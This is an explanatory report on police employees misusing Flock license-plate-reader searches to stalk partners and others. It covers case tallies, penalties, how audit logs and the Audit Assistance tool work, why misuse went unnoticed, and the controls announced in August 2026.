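Officers often revealed their own misuse in a text, as Steffman did and Morales allegedly did. Michael McSherry, an officer in Leechburg, Pennsylvania, sent his wife a screenshot of her plate in a search result from one of Flock's competitors. "Plate readers dont lie," he wrote. An officer who wants to frighten a woman has a reason to let her know that he is watching. The known cases probably include too few officers who only wanted to know where a woman was, since they had every reason to keep quiet and their victims may never have found out.

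Other victims found the searches themselves. In Milwaukee, a woman and her ex-partner looked up their plates on Have I Been Flocked, a website that compiles search logs from public records. They found that Josue Ayala, the officer she was dating, had allegedly searched for them nearly 180 times in two months. The woman in Stow learned of the searches in her case from the same site.

Reporters have used such records too. Journalists at TCPalm, a Florida news outlet, noticed unusual patterns in a sheriff's office's search data, and authorities arrested a deputy who had allegedly searched 300 times for a woman he wanted to date. A question from a Post reporter led to an investigation of an officer in Georgetown, Indiana. In Jefferson Parish, Louisiana, the sheriff's office fired a deputy after a reporter's inquiry led it to discover that he had searched for his ex-fiancée thousands of times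 over several years. She told investigators that she had known about the searches. In each case, the agency had access to the same or better records than the reporter did.

The Institute for Justice says that internal investigations first uncovered only a few of the cases. That may be changing, since most of the cases on its list that audits uncovered date from 2026. Many of these are from Georgia, including the Savannah case, in which state agents later arrested three former officers and a former civilian employee, according to FOX 5 Atlanta's *4 former Savannah police employees arrested for misusing Flock cameras*. In July 2026 the state also arrested five former officers in Albany, Georgia, whom Flock's Audit Assistance tool had flagged. The Georgia Bureau of Investigation's *GBI Arrests Five Former Albany Police Department Officers* (2026) lists 11 counts of misusing plate data against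 one of them and two against another, so the tool evidently did not flag only officers with thousands of searches.

Tehrangi Chapman, the Milwaukee detective who investigated Ayala, now faces charges himself, CBS 58 reported in *2 MPD officers charged with misusing Flock cameras*. Prosecutors say he used Flock to surveil someone and admitted to putting a GPS tracker on that person's car.

### Why victims struggle to report a police officer

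A woman who thinks a police officer is stalking her would normally report it to the police, but the officer or his colleagues may handle her complaint. He has a badge and a gun, and he may be able to use the cameras to find her. Adam Dodge, a former family-law attorney who trains people in digital safety, told the Post that victims fear nobody will believe them and that the officer will retaliate.

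Alexandria Griffith, McSherry's wife, said she repeatedly warned the Leechburg police and the district attorney's office that he had stalked and threatened her, and that both dismissed her. Within days, according to a police report, he confronted her with a gun at her parents' home, shoved her and their 4-year-old son, and threatened to kill himself. McSherry told the Post that he regretted misusing the plate reader but disputed the report's description of the confrontation. He pleaded guilty to stalking and official oppression.

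Complaints seem to have been more likely to succeed when they reached someone outside the officer's department. Bakely's case advanced once the county sheriff referred it to the state, and the woman in Menasha complained directly to another police force.

A court order doesn't necessarily stop the searches either. An officer in Shively, Kentucky, allegedly searched for his child's mother thousands of times in early 2026, after a court had issued an order of protection against him. The department could have suspended his log-in when the court issued the order. Vanny and Oppedyk also kept their access after they came under suspicion.

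### What happened to the officers

The penalties in cases that have ended, as reported by the Post and the Institute for Justice, vary widely:

| Agency | Result | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Riverside County, California | Jury conviction on ten charges, including stalking | Six years in prison |
| Leechburg, Pennsylvania | Guilty plea to stalking and official oppression | About 11 months in jail |
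| Orange City, Florida | No-contest plea to unauthorized computer use | Five years' probation and a $618 fine |
| Kechi, Kansas | Guilty plea to computer crime and stalking | Fired; lost police certification; 18 months' probation |
| Niceville, Florida | No-contest plea to computer misuse, stalking and battery | Fired; probation |
| San Jose, California | No criminal charge | Fired |
| Porter County, Indiana | Internal discipline | Demotion, unpaid suspension and loss of Flock access |
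| Fort Bend County, Texas | Internal discipline | Two-day suspension |
| Jerome County, Idaho | No criminal charge | None; the sheriff left office early |

State law explains part of these differences in punishment, because only some states make misusing plate readers a separate crime. The number of searches does not explain them. Both officers who went to prison or jail had done much more than look up license plates, while a detective in Kingsville, Texas, resigned during an investigation of 5,300 alleged searches, and the Institute for Justice mentions no charge against him.

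Langley told CNN that officers usually only lose their jobs, while the Institute for Justice says that nearly all of the officers on its list lost their jobs and faced criminal charges. The list's entries suggest that charges are more common than Langley said but less common than the institute says. More than a third of the roughly 90 entries mention no criminal charge, although several of those officers were still under investigation or awaiting a prosecutor's decision. Quiet resignations are less likely than arrests to make the news, so the share of officers who face charges is probably lower than the list implies.

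An officer who resigns can sometimes leave on good terms. The sheriff's office in Kenosha County, Wisconsin, gave severance pay to a deputy who quit after internal investigators found that he had used Flock to monitor a colleague. Prosecutors charged him with two felonies in August 2026. Ayala, the Milwaukee officer, also resigned, and pleaded guilty in June 2026.

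## How many officers have misused the network?

By mid-October 2026, about 215 police employees had been accused of misusing plate readers, nearly all of them on Flock's system. This figure is a tally of the relevant entries in *The IJ Database of ALPR Abuse* (2026), which the Institute for Justice, a law firm, compiles from news reports and public records. It is about four times the Washington Post's August count of at least 50, mainly because many more cases came to light between the two counts. Nobody knows how many other employees misused the readers without getting caught.

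### What each count measures

The Washington Post based its count on police and court records. Authorities had only accused some of the 50 officers, so not all 50 were charged. At least 26 cases had a romantic motive, and there may be more because in other cases police and prosecutors had not said whom the officer was looking up. About a week later, the Post had confirmed more than a dozen further cases, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Flock unveils changes after Post report on police misuse of its network* (2026).

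One of the Institute for Justice's two counts is a list of stalking cases, which had 14 entries when the institute first published it in April 2026 and about 90 by mid-November.

The other is the broader database, which the firm announced on August 12 in the Institute for Justice's *Public Interest Law Firm Releases New Page Tracking License Plate Reader Abuse* (2026). It started with more than 140 incidents and had 197 in early September and 279 by mid-October. Those 279 break down as follows:

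| Label in the database | Entries | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Stalking | 82 | Tracking a current, former or hoped-for partner, a romantic rival or a relative |
| Non-law-enforcement use | 131 | An officer's personal or unspecified misuse |
| Error | 36 | A camera misread a plate, or an officer misinterpreted the data |
| Other misuse | 28 | Policy violations, unauthorized data sharing and similar |
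| No label | 2 | Both concern alleged misuse by individual officers |

The institute applies the label "non-law-enforcement use" to police employees who searched for personal or undisclosed reasons, not to outsiders such as a homeowners association. These entries, the stalking cases and the two entries without a label add up to 215. A few of the people are dispatchers, secretaries or analysts rather than sworn officers. Many have not been to trial, and investigators may clear some of them.

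The institute probably undercounts stalking, because police departments often announce that they have fired someone without saying whom the person looked up, and the institute then files the case under non-law-enforcement use. In early September it listed two Savannah officers under that label. By mid-October it had moved both to stalking, because one had allegedly made 400 searches for an ex-girlfriend and another person he knew, and the other had allegedly made more than 400 for a romantic rival.

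The total of 279 is harder to interpret than the 215 because its entries differ so much in scale. One covers a fired deputy, another covers at least 56 apparent violations in Alexandria, Virginia, and a third covers more than 1.6 million searches of San Francisco's records by out-of-state authorities. The institute leaves out plate readers mounted on patrol cars, so an officer who misused only those would not appear.

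Some news outlets have used such totals carelessly. Tech Times UK's *Flock AI Scandal Explodes as Five More Cops Face Criminal Charges* (2026) put "documented violations" at more than 244 in late September and called the misuse an "institutional epidemic." That figure is consistent with the institute's database, whose total was growing from 197 to 279 at the time. If it came from there, it includes dozens of camera errors.

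### One in 2,800

Flock officials told the Post that officers who misuse the system are a small share of its 140,000 active users. The Post's 50 cases work out to one known misuser for every 2,800 users, or about one in 3,000 if only the 46 Flock cases are counted. The roughly 200 Flock cases in the institute's database by mid-October work out to one in 700.

Percentages can make the problem sound smaller than it is. If 99.9 percent of Flock's users use the network properly, the other 0.1 percent is 140 people. Known cases already exceed that number, although some of the people involved lost their access before 2026.

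None of these ratios is a rate of misuse. The top number includes only people who got caught, so a department that never checks its logs may add no cases even if its officers misuse the network. AJC (2026), the Atlanta newspaper, describes the bottom number, 140,000, as the users who access the data each month. But the known cases go back to 2021, and officers have joined, left and changed jobs since then, so more than 140,000 people must have had a log-in at some point. Counting all of them would lower the ratios.

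These two errors have opposite effects, but they probably differ in size. Staff turnover might double the number of people who have had access. If police catch only one misuser in ten, the true number of misusers is ten times the known number.

### How many get away with it

Flock treated the recent arrests as proof that its auditing tool works, saying that identification of misuse "went up" after it introduced the tool. Chad Marlow, senior policy counsel at the ACLU, replied that without knowing how many officers misuse the system, nobody can tell whether the audits catch 95 percent of them or 5 percent. He wants an independent evaluator to test the tool.

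The arithmetic is simple. The true number of misusers is the known number divided by the share who get caught:

| Share of misusers caught | True number if 50 are known | True number if 200 are known | The latter as a share of 140,000 users |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 400 | 0.3% (1 in 350) |
| 20% | 250 | 1,000 | 0.7% (1 in 140) |
| 5% | 1,000 | 4,000 | 2.9% (1 in 35) |

If 1,000 officers had misused the cameras and police had caught 5 percent of them by August and 20 percent by October, the number of known cases would have risen from 50 to 200 without any change in how officers behaved.

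The August count probably missed many people who had already misused the network. The institute's database roughly doubled in the two months after its launch, and many of the cases departments uncovered in those months involved searches from months or years earlier. The Post and the institute may have used different rules for what to include, so the Post's 46 Flock cases in August and the institute's roughly 200 in October are not strictly comparable. Still, most of the people on the October list were missing from the August one. If most of those missing people had already started their improper searches by August, fewer than half of all misusers were publicly known when the Post published its investigation, and possibly far fewer.

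The Institute for Justice calls its list of stalking cases "almost certainly an undercount." It says some police misconduct goes undetected and departments likely resolve some cases quietly.

Audits don't always find misuse. In McDonough, Georgia, Flock's auditing system flagged 32 searches between January and July 2026, and the police department concluded that all of them complied with its policy, WSB-TV reported. An audit that clears everyone is less newsworthy than an arrest, so news reports may give the impression that every department has offenders. But the McDonough police were reviewing their own officers, and Flock's tool may have missed searches it should have flagged.

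### Why so many of the cases are in Georgia

Georgia has about 3 percent of the US population. *Database Shows Abuse of License Plate Readers; Police Defend Their Use* (Jarrett, 2026) found that the state accounted for 57 of the 170 incidents in the institute's database on August 26, or a third. By mid-October, it accounted for 85 of 279.

Jarrett attributes this to Georgia's police having been among the first to use the technology, which comes from an Atlanta company. That probably explains part of it, since more cameras and more log-ins mean more opportunities for misuse. Christopher Ingraham, the investigative reporter who compiles the institute's stalking list, told Jarrett he believed Flock had introduced its auditing tool in Georgia first. He inferred this from departments there firing or arresting six or eight people at once, so his inference can't prove that the tool caused that pattern.

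Georgia accounts for about 15 percent of the database entries dated before April 2026, when Flock launched Audit Assistance, and about 40 percent of those dated later. The split is rough because the institute dates an entry by when the misuse began, if known, and otherwise by when the public first heard of it. Still, it seems more likely that Georgia's departments started looking for misuse than that their officers suddenly became much worse than those elsewhere.

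Georgia's share has since begun to fall. The database grew by 109 entries between late August and mid-October, and 28 of them, about a quarter, came from Georgia. This is consistent with departments in other states starting to catch up.

The kinds of cases found also suggest closer checking. Officers in Fayetteville allegedly looked up themselves, friends or family members, and a Tift County deputy lost his rank for running searches on himself, which no victim would have reported. DeKalb County suspended eight police employees over violations it had found in an audit, and none had been fired or charged when the AJC asked. In a state where police rarely audit searches, most of these people would probably have gone unnoticed.

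Georgia is also one of at least eight states that have made misusing a plate reader a crime. Officers there can be arrested for policy violations that would end in a private reprimand in other states, and the Georgia Bureau of Investigation announces many of these arrests in news releases. The law therefore makes cases easier to count, even if it has no effect on how many officers misuse the cameras.

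If Georgia's numbers mostly reflect better detection, they give a rough idea of what other states might find. Georgia has 82 known misusers, excluding two camera errors and a case of data passed to a private company. If Georgia has a tenth of Flock's users, the same rate across the whole network would mean about 820 misusers. If its share of users is closer to its share of the population, the total would be around 2,500. Both estimates assume that Georgia's officers are no worse than average, and neither includes misusers whom Georgia's audits missed. By these estimates, the 200 or so known Flock cases would be between a tenth and a quarter of the total, so the true figure would fall between the bottom two rows of the table.

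### "Truly a nonissue"

David Ulevitch is a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which has invested in Flock. He told the Post that the more than 40 Flock cases known at the time were "an infinitesimally small number" relative to the hundreds of thousands of officers nationwide, and called the matter "truly a nonissue." He also credited Flock with the discipline that followed, saying that 40 officers had faced consequences they would otherwise have escaped.

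He is very likely right that most officers don't misuse the cameras. Even if police catch only 5 percent of misusers, about 97 percent of Flock's users have done nothing wrong. But his comparison is too generous to the company because he divided the known cases by all the officers in the country, many of whom have no Flock log-in. Within about ten weeks, the number of known cases had also more than quadrupled from the number he called infinitesimal.

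Ulevitch's point about discipline is only partly convincing. Flock's logs provided evidence against these officers, but some of them might never have tracked anyone without the cameras. Langley made a similar argument about a week later, saying that Flock had "found cops that abused their power." He added, "I want to find all of them." If there are more to find, the number of known cases can't show that the problem is negligible.

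A low rate would not show that the problem is small, because one officer can do so much with a log-in. A sheriff's deputy in Greenfield, Indiana, faces over 400 felony charges for more than 6,000 alleged searches for his wife, an ex-girlfriend and other people he knew. He counts only once in Ulevitch's calculation. If the estimate from Georgia is roughly right, there are several hundred to a few thousand people like him or like the deputy who searched for himself, and the known cases don't show how many of the uncaught ones are dangerous.

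### Older police databases

Police officers could look people up for private reasons long before Flock existed. Max Isaacs of New York University's Policing Project told the Post that most agencies prohibit personal use of any police database, and many treat it as grounds for firing. The institute's entries describe at least seven officers accused of misusing both plate readers and other systems.

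Langley mentioned on CNN 7,000 potential abuses of California's motor-vehicle database. That is over 30 times the number of police employees nationwide known to have misused plate readers, but it counts abuses, not officers. If each abuse was one improper search, the officer in Lufkin, Texas, who allegedly ran more than 10,000 Flock searches exceeded California's total. The figure supports Langley's claim that the problem is older than his company, but it doesn't establish whether officers misuse plate readers more or less often than older databases.

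A motor-vehicle record gives the owner's name and address, which rarely change, so an officer stalking someone may need to look only once. A plate reader can give him a new location every day, which is probably why so many of the accused searched for the same car hundreds or thousands of times. If someone reviews the search logs, these repeated searches should be much easier to spot than a single improper address lookup.

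## How did Flock's audit logs work, and why did they miss so much misuse?

In almost every known case, Flock's system recorded the improper searches as officers made them, but nobody at their departments noticed until much later. The audit log works like a spreadsheet, with one line per search. It gave investigators strong evidence once they had a reason to check a particular officer, but before April 2026 Flock had no widely available tool that alerted supervisors to such officers. Officers could also enter almost anything as the reason for a search, which made checking the log harder for the few people who tried.

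### What one entry contains

Cris van Pelt, a critic of Flock who collects released logs, reproduced several entries in *Flock Decides Cops Can't Be Trusted with Cop Data* (2025). The entry below records a search by federal postal inspectors. The last column is about the agencies whose cameras the inspectors searched, because Flock began hiding parts of the log from such agencies in December 2025.

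| Field | Example | What it records | Visible to searched agencies in late December 2025? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name | Hidden | The account that ran the search | No |
| Agency | US Postal Inspection Service | The officer's employer | Yes |
| Networks searched | 3,241 | How many customers' sets of cameras the search covered | Yes |
| Cameras searched | 54,164 | How many cameras it covered | Yes |
| Time frame | November 10–17, 2025 | The period the officer wanted records for | Yes |
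| License plate | Hidden | The plate the officer entered | No |
| Reason | 4238996 | The officer's stated purpose | Yes, but Flock planned to remove it |
| Case number | 4238996 | A number from the agency's own records | Yes |
| Filters | Hidden | Vehicle features such as color | No |
| Search time | November 17, 2025, 10:30 p.m. UTC | When the officer ran the search | Yes |
| Search type | Lookup | The kind of search | Yes |
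| Text prompt | Blank | Probably a description in everyday language | Unclear |
| Moderation | Blank | Probably whether a filter objected to the search | Unclear |

A log entry has no field for the car's owner or for the sightings the search returned. A supervisor reading Michael Steffman's log in Braselton would have seen a plate number, and would have had to look up the registration to learn that the car belonged to Steffman's ex-girlfriend.

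The log also identifies only the account, which someone else may be using. In Indianapolis, Matthew Binford said he had used a colleague's log-in. In Effingham County, Georgia, state investigators accuse a former sheriff's office employee of accessing the office's Flock system more than 60 times in three weeks after he had left to work for a prosecutor, AJC reported. A supervisor who checked the log might have questioned why a former employee still appeared in it. The office could also have closed his account when he left.

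### Who could read the log

Flock records each search in two kinds of audit log. The organization audit lists the searches by an agency's own officers, with their full names, and only that agency can open it. The network audit lists searches of an agency's cameras, including those by outsiders. About three-quarters of Flock's police customers share their data nationally, according to the ACLU of Oregon, so a single nationwide search should add a line to the network audits of thousands of departments.

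Those departments could in theory notice a stalker whose own department ignores him, but they could see very little about him. Van Pelt wrote in *Secret Searches* that network audits shortened outside officers' names to forms like "J. Smi," and that some accounts appeared only as "a" or "B. 478." He also found that different agencies' logs sometimes disagreed about the same search, even about which agency had run it. Flock describes the logs as tamper-proof, and the disagreements don't prove tampering, since agencies edit logs before releasing them. But they do make one department's copy weak evidence against another department's officer.

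Few departments could have read their whole network audit anyway. HaveIBeenFlocked's *Data update* (2026) summarized logs released by Aurora, a small town in Missouri. The log of its own officers' searches had 70 entries, while the network audit had 116,067 for March 2026 alone, almost half of them from Houston, roughly 700 miles away. Reading the March audit at ten seconds per entry would take about 320 hours, or a month of full-time work for two people.

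EFF found hundreds of searches between June 2024 and October 2025 in which officers typed terms such as "roma" or a slur for Romani people, often without mentioning a suspected crime. The searches ran through thousands of police departments' systems, and apparently none of those departments objected.

Residents couldn't open either log. They could request a copy under their state's public-records law, but departments usually blacked out the plate numbers first, according to 404 Media's *Police Unmask Millions of Surveillance Targets Because of Flock Redaction Error*. WSB-TV reported that more than 1,500 agencies, or about one in five, also run a transparency portal, a public web page with the agency's policies, sharing agreements and search activity.

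Van Pelt wrote that, by default, the portals leave out officers' names, case numbers and search filters. The portals once gave each user a fixed code, which let outsiders see when one person had run a series of searches. By van Pelt's account, Flock and police departments replaced the codes with the word "redacted" after his site used them to identify officers. Residents can now use a portal to see how often the local police search, but not whether one officer keeps searching for the same car.

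### Why a log deters only if someone reads it

An audit log deters an officer only if he expects someone to check it. Only 13 states require police to audit plate-reader searches, according to New York University's Policing Project. An officer who has run hundreds of improper searches without hearing from a supervisor can reasonably conclude that nobody checks the log.

Audit logs helped to prove many of the misuse cases, but detection usually began with a victim's complaint. Flock Safety's *What Happens if a Law Enforcement Officer Misuses the Flock System?* (2026) defends the system's design by arguing that people inclined to abuse their power would do so without the technology too, and would be less likely to get caught. It says the logs often helped to identify the officer. But Flock knew that auditing was weak. When it launched its automated audit tool in April 2026, the announcement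 described traditional auditing as "manual, tedious, and reactive," according to Police Magazine's *Flock Safety Introduces Audit Assistance, Its Latest Trust & Compliance Tool* (2026).

Langley has said that in a large department the log is too big for anything beyond spot checks. Suppose a supervisor checks a random 1 percent of searches. The chance that this sample includes at least one of an officer's *n* improper searches is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is about 5 percent for the five searches in the Menasha case and more than 99 percent for Steffman's roughly 600. But even after finding one of Steffman's searches, the supervisor would have seen only a plate and a stated reason, and probably would not have looked further.

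Counting how often each plate was searched is much more revealing, and volunteers in Joplin, Missouri, showed that it is easy to do. A group called DeFlock Joplin obtained a network audit from Washington State and noticed suspicious activity in the Joplin area, according to The Chart, a local student newspaper. The group sorted the searches by how many times each plate had been looked up and over how long. A few plates "jumped out at us right away," a member told KSMU (2026), a Missouri public radio station. The group also found that one user had run almost a quarter of the Joplin police department's searches in 2025.

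The Chart reported that an investigation then confirmed a Joplin officer had been abusing the system. Any police department can do the same count on its own log with an ordinary spreadsheet. So the log's length is a poor excuse for missing an officer who searched for one car hundreds of times, though it is a better excuse for missing one who searched for it five times.

### "LMAO" and "investigation"

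Until December 2025, officers could type anything as the reason for a search. DeFlock Joplin found that 85 percent of the searches in the police logs it obtained had a one-word reason, such as "suspicious" or "drugs," and that officers had linked less than 3 percent to a criminal case, The Washington Post reported.

The problem extended beyond Joplin. Dave Maass, who investigates police technology at EFF, told the Wisconsin Examiner about an audit covering 11.4 million searches over six months. About 14.5 percent, or 1.65 million, gave only the word "investigation" as the reason, and another 22,743 gave only dots. In Waukesha, Wisconsin, one officer entered a single period as the reason for nearly 400 searches. The police department said the officer had received extra training and that the behavior had stopped after the Examiner asked about it.

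City rules didn't necessarily help. Austin's city council had listed acceptable reasons for searches when it reauthorized the city's plate readers. In one quarter of 2025, according to The Austin Chronicle, more than 20 percent of searches had neither a case number nor a clear reason from the list. The share had been 11 percent and 16 percent in the last two quarters of 2024.

In September 2026 an EFF analysis drew attention to jokes and gibberish in the logs. One officer wrote "LMAO" for a search of 19,000 cameras in 1,558 cities, according to Tech Times UK's *A Cop Searched 19,000 Flock Cameras Across 1,558 Cities. His Reason* (2026). Others wrote "idk," according to TechSpot's *Records show police justified Flock license plate searches* (2026). Another officer's entry became the title of Collins's *‘I don’t remember the case number leave me alone'* (2026).

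Some odd entries may be legitimate. RANGE Media, a news outlet in Spokane, Washington, listed "Operation Pimp Juice" among the ridiculous-sounding reasons in the county's network audit, but that could be the name of a real police operation, and someone reading the log at another agency has no way to tell.

Searches logged as "investigation" are probably a bigger problem than the jokes that made headlines, because a stalker's search could go unnoticed among more than a million others with the same label. A supervisor who sees "LMAO" at least knows to ask about it.

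### Case codes, blocked words and menus

In July 2025 Flock let agencies require a case code for every search. A supervisor still has to look up the code and check whether the car is connected to the case, but a word like "drugs" gives them no file to check. Jay Stanley of the ACLU told the Post that requiring a code would "make lying harder and detection easier," at least in a department managed well enough to care.

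Langley said executives hadn't made such settings mandatory because they expected more local officials to turn them on. "And they haven't," he conceded in an interview that The Philadelphia Inquirer carried.

Flock also tried to block some searches based on the reason an officer gave. After out-of-state agencies searched Illinois cameras in ways Illinois law forbids, the company launched a filter in June 2025. If the stated reason contained a forbidden term, the system left out the Illinois data, according to Flock Safety (2025). The ACLU (2026) reported that officers quickly found they could enter "investigation" or even "hehehe" instead. Van Pelt adds that Flock didn't log the searches it blocked. If so, an officer could try again with a different reason and leave no record of the first attempt.

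Since December 2025, officers have had to choose an offense type from a menu based on the FBI's crime categories, as Flock Safety (2026) told police in California. The menu makes the logs easier to sort and prevents most joke entries, but it does little to stop lying, because an officer who is stalking someone can select "burglary" as easily as he could type "investigation."

### Have I Been Flocked

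Van Pelt built his website, Have I Been Flocked, largely from logs that police departments had released by mistake. At least four departments had answered public-records requests with complete logs, including the plate numbers. Each network audit includes searches by outside agencies, so one department's mistake could expose officers and suspects across the country. One such file listed more than 700,000 searches from June 2025 alone, 404 Media reported. By the time of that report, the site covered more than 2.3 million plates and tens of millions of searches, by its own count.

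A visitor to HaveIBeenFlocked enters a plate number and sees whether police have searched for it and, if so, where and when. Many records also show the officer's name and stated reason. Van Pelt intended the site partly for victims of stalking. The site's *Two Tales of Real-World Flock Abuse* explains that if an ex's name appears 411 times with the reason "inv," the car's owner is probably a stalking victim.

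Marci Bakely used the site in much the same way. Steffman had told her that he had looked up her plate just once. Months later, she heard about the site on the local news and found that he had sometimes looked up her plate dozens of times in a week. The women in Milwaukee and Stow also used the site, and TCPalm's reporters in Florida worked from similar logs.

However, a driver who finds nothing on the site may still have been tracked, because the site includes only logs that departments have released, and many of those lack plate numbers or names.

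The site also creates risks. A drug dealer could enter his own plate and find that detectives had searched for it under "drug trafficking." 404 Media and EFF had complete logs and chose not to publish them, in EFF's case to avoid exposing the people police had searched for. Officers had also put sensitive details in the reason field. Van Pelt wrote in *Flock Tells Customers to Disable Nationwide Lookup* that one Houston entry contained a person's name, date of birth, phone number and criminal history, and went to more than 3,000 agencies. He blamed Flock for letting officers paste unlimited text into the field.

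### What Flock removed in December 2025

On December 9, 2025, Flock told police customers that network audits would no longer include officers' names, the plates they had searched for, the vehicle fingerprint or the free-text reason. In an email, *What you Need to Know About Recent Online Disclosures* (2025), senior vice president Chris Colwell wrote that the changes would protect active investigations and officers' safety, and that a third-party website had begun compiling released logs. For each search of its cameras, an agency would still see which agency had searched, the date, the offense type and an identifier.

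Colwell said the change was planned for January 31, but at least part of it came sooner. One police department told a records requester that Flock had updated the system on December 11 and that names, plates and vehicle fingerprints were gone. On the same day, the FBI told agencies that Flock had committed to removing officers' usernames from future audits, according to HaveIBeenFlocked's *Flock and Cyble*.

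Cyble, a company acting for Flock, also asked van Pelt's web hosts to take the website down, arguing that it endangered officers and violated Flock's intellectual property. One of the hosts, Cloudflare, "found insufficient evidence of a violation." Flock told 404 Media that the site was "doxxing cops during active investigations."

The concern about investigations is legitimate, but Flock could have addressed it more narrowly by automatically blacking out plates whenever a department exported a log for the public. Instead, as 404 Media pointed out, it withheld the names and plates from police departments themselves. In June 2025 Langley had promised that each search and its reason would be "preserved permanently in the audit trail of every agency" whose cameras an officer had searched.

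The organization audit still has the full record, so an officer's own department can catch him as easily as before. Other departments mostly can't, because names and plates are now hidden from them. They can ask his department about a particular search, but they can't see that one person has looked up the same plate 300 times. DeFlock Joplin found its first evidence against a Missouri officer in a log released in Washington State, and it probably could not have done so if names and plates had been hidden. Hiding them matters most when the offender is the police chief, since his own department is the least likely to investigate him.

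404 Media reported that some police received guidance to be "as vague as permissible" about why they use Flock, which would make the logs even less useful.

### How Audit Assistance works

Flock had promised automated audit alerts by the end of 2025 but didn't make Audit Assistance generally available until the following April. The software continuously compares officers' searches with their agency's typical usage and flags those that look unusual. The known warning signs include:

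- repeated searches for one plate
- bursts of searches in the middle of the night
- searches by officers who are off duty
- searches for one plate under several different case numbers, an example given by Kantra (2026)

Flock won't disclose the tool's full criteria, arguing that doing so would help bad actors avoid detection. That is reasonable, but it means outsiders can't judge what the tool misses. Max Isaacs of the Policing Project recommended "a healthy dose of skepticism" toward it and said it shouldn't replace human auditing until there is evidence that it works.

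Because the software compares officers with their own agency's typical usage, it may not flag personal searches in a department where they are common. It could also miss an officer who makes only a handful of personal searches during a normal shift.

When the tool flags a search, it sends a notice within the Flock system to the agency's administrator, who decides whether to investigate. In some towns the administrator is the police chief. If Braselton had used the tool while Steffman was chief and made him the administrator, he would have received the notices about his own searches.

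Most agencies didn't switch the tool on, even though it was free. A Flock spokesman told the Post in early August 2026 that roughly one in four had done so, and the company put the figure at more than a third when it announced on August 13 that the tool would become mandatory. About 7,000 agencies were on the network, so even by the higher figure, well over 4,000 hadn't turned it on.

### What it found in Albany, Savannah and Bibb County

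The case of the five Albany officers was the first publicly confirmed one in which Audit Assistance helped uncover police misconduct, according to Flock Safety's *Flock’s Audit Assistance Surfaces License Plate Reader Misuse in Albany, Georgia* (2026). Albany police requested a state investigation on June 25, ten weeks after the tool's launch, the Georgia Bureau of Investigation (2026) said. Savannah police opened their internal investigation on July 27 and have since added weekly audits by their professional-standards office. They could have started these audits at any time without the software.

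In Bibb County, which includes Macon, the tool flagged three queries, and the sheriff's office blocked the three deputies' access to Flock while it investigated. They resigned, and on August 10 police arrested them on charges that included stalking. The sheriff, David Davis, told The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026) that "they weren't chasing burglars and robbers" and that the searches all had a personal connection. It was unclear whether the people they allegedly monitored knew. The best argument for the tool is probably that it doesn't depend on a victim suspecting that someone is tracking her, as the older way of catching officers did.

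The Georgia cases also show how long evidence of misuse could go unnoticed in the logs. In Cherokee County, a deputy's alleged misuse ran from October 2023 to December 2025, according to FOX 5 Atlanta's *Hall County Flock audit exposes more unauthorized searches*. The Polk County police officer whom state agents arrested in the summer of 2026 allegedly misused another department's system in 2024 and 2025. Their departments could have found these searches in the logs at the time.

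The thousands of agencies that had not switched on Audit Assistance by August therefore probably had similar evidence. The amount is hard to estimate because the agencies that volunteered for the tool may differ from the rest. Some may have turned it on because they already suspected a problem, in which case the others would have less to find. But departments that volunteer for extra scrutiny may also supervise their officers more closely, which would leave more to find at the others. Some departments, like McDonough's, would probably find no offenders.

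## What did the August 2026 controls change, and which misuse would they stop?

Flock's August 13 package requires every police agency on the network to switch on Audit Assistance by the end of 2026. Officers will also have to enter a case code for each search, and the default retention period has dropped from 30 days to seven. These controls should make it much harder for an officer to look up an ex-girlfriend's car every day for a year without anyone noticing. They would do less to stop an officer who runs a few searches under a plausible case code, and very little to stop a police chief who manages his own department's Flock accounts.

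### What is compulsory and what is optional

Langley announced a mix of requirements, defaults and options. TechSpot's *Flock is finally requiring police to have a real reason* (2026) reports that Flock described its progress in a September letter to Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri who is investigating the company.

| Control | Status | Date promised | Known progress |
|---|---|---|---|
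| Seven-day retention | Default for new customers, recommended to existing ones | August 13 | In effect, but existing customers must opt in |
| Evidence Mode | Optional, and free with seven-day retention | "In the coming weeks" | Unclear |
| Sharing limited by type of offense | Optional for each city | None given | Unclear, though officers already choose an offense from a menu |
| Audit Assistance | Required | End of 2026 | More than a third of customers had it in August |
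| Automatic lockout | Applied by Flock's software | None given | Still in development in late September |
| Case codes | Required, except in emergencies | End of 2026 | Optional since July 2025 |
| Multi-factor authentication | Required | Start of August 2026 | In effect |
| Bishop Fox security review | Commissioned by Flock | September 2026 | Summary published September 22 |
| Vulnerability disclosure program | Voluntary, for outside researchers | August 2026 | Open |

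Police can't opt out of Audit Assistance, case codes or multi-factor authentication, and presumably won't be able to opt out of the lockout either. Cities still decide how long to keep records and which offenses outside agencies may search for.

### Five kinds of misuse

An officer might look up a neighbor's car once, out of curiosity. He might search for his ex-wife's car a dozen times a day, enter the number of an unrelated burglary case as his reason, or use a colleague's log-in. Or he might be the police chief and also the administrator who reviews suspicious searches. The main controls would probably work as follows:

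| Misuse | Seven-day retention | Audit Assistance and lockout | Case codes | Multi-factor authentication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One curiosity search | Reveals a week instead of a month | Unlikely to notice | May deter it | No effect |
| A dozen searches a day | Little effect | Likely to catch it | Officer must keep lying | No effect |
| False case code | Depends on how often he searches | Works only if the searches look unusual | Works only if someone checks the case file | No effect |
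| Borrowed log-in | Depends on how often he searches | May flag the wrong officer | May point to the wrong officer | Stops a stolen password, but not a shared session |
| Chief who is also administrator | Depends on how often he searches | Chief receives the notices | Chief checks his own codes | No effect |

The columns overlap in practice. A chief can search a dozen times a day under a false code, and an officer with a borrowed login may search only once.

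### What a week of records reveals

Suppose cameras photograph a woman's car four times a day, about as often as they photographed one of the plaintiffs in Norfolk. One search by her former husband would return about 120 sightings with 30-day retention and about 28 with seven-day retention. The shorter period would protect her well against someone who searches only once.

If he searches every evening, the first search returns 28 sightings and each later one adds about four, so after a year he has seen almost 1,500. With 30-day retention he would have seen only about 90 more, all from the weeks before he started. The system deletes its copies after seven days, but he can keep screenshots and remember what he saw.

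Fortune (2026) reports that Christopher Goodson, the officer in Haines City, Florida, searched for his estranged wife's car more than 700 times between September 2024 and June 2026, or about once a day. With seven-day retention, he could have seen every sighting in that period by searching only once a week. That would have taken about 95 searches, compared with about 22 if the system had kept records for 30 days. Another benefit of the shorter period is therefore that a stalker who wants a complete history has to leave at least four times as many entries in the audit log.

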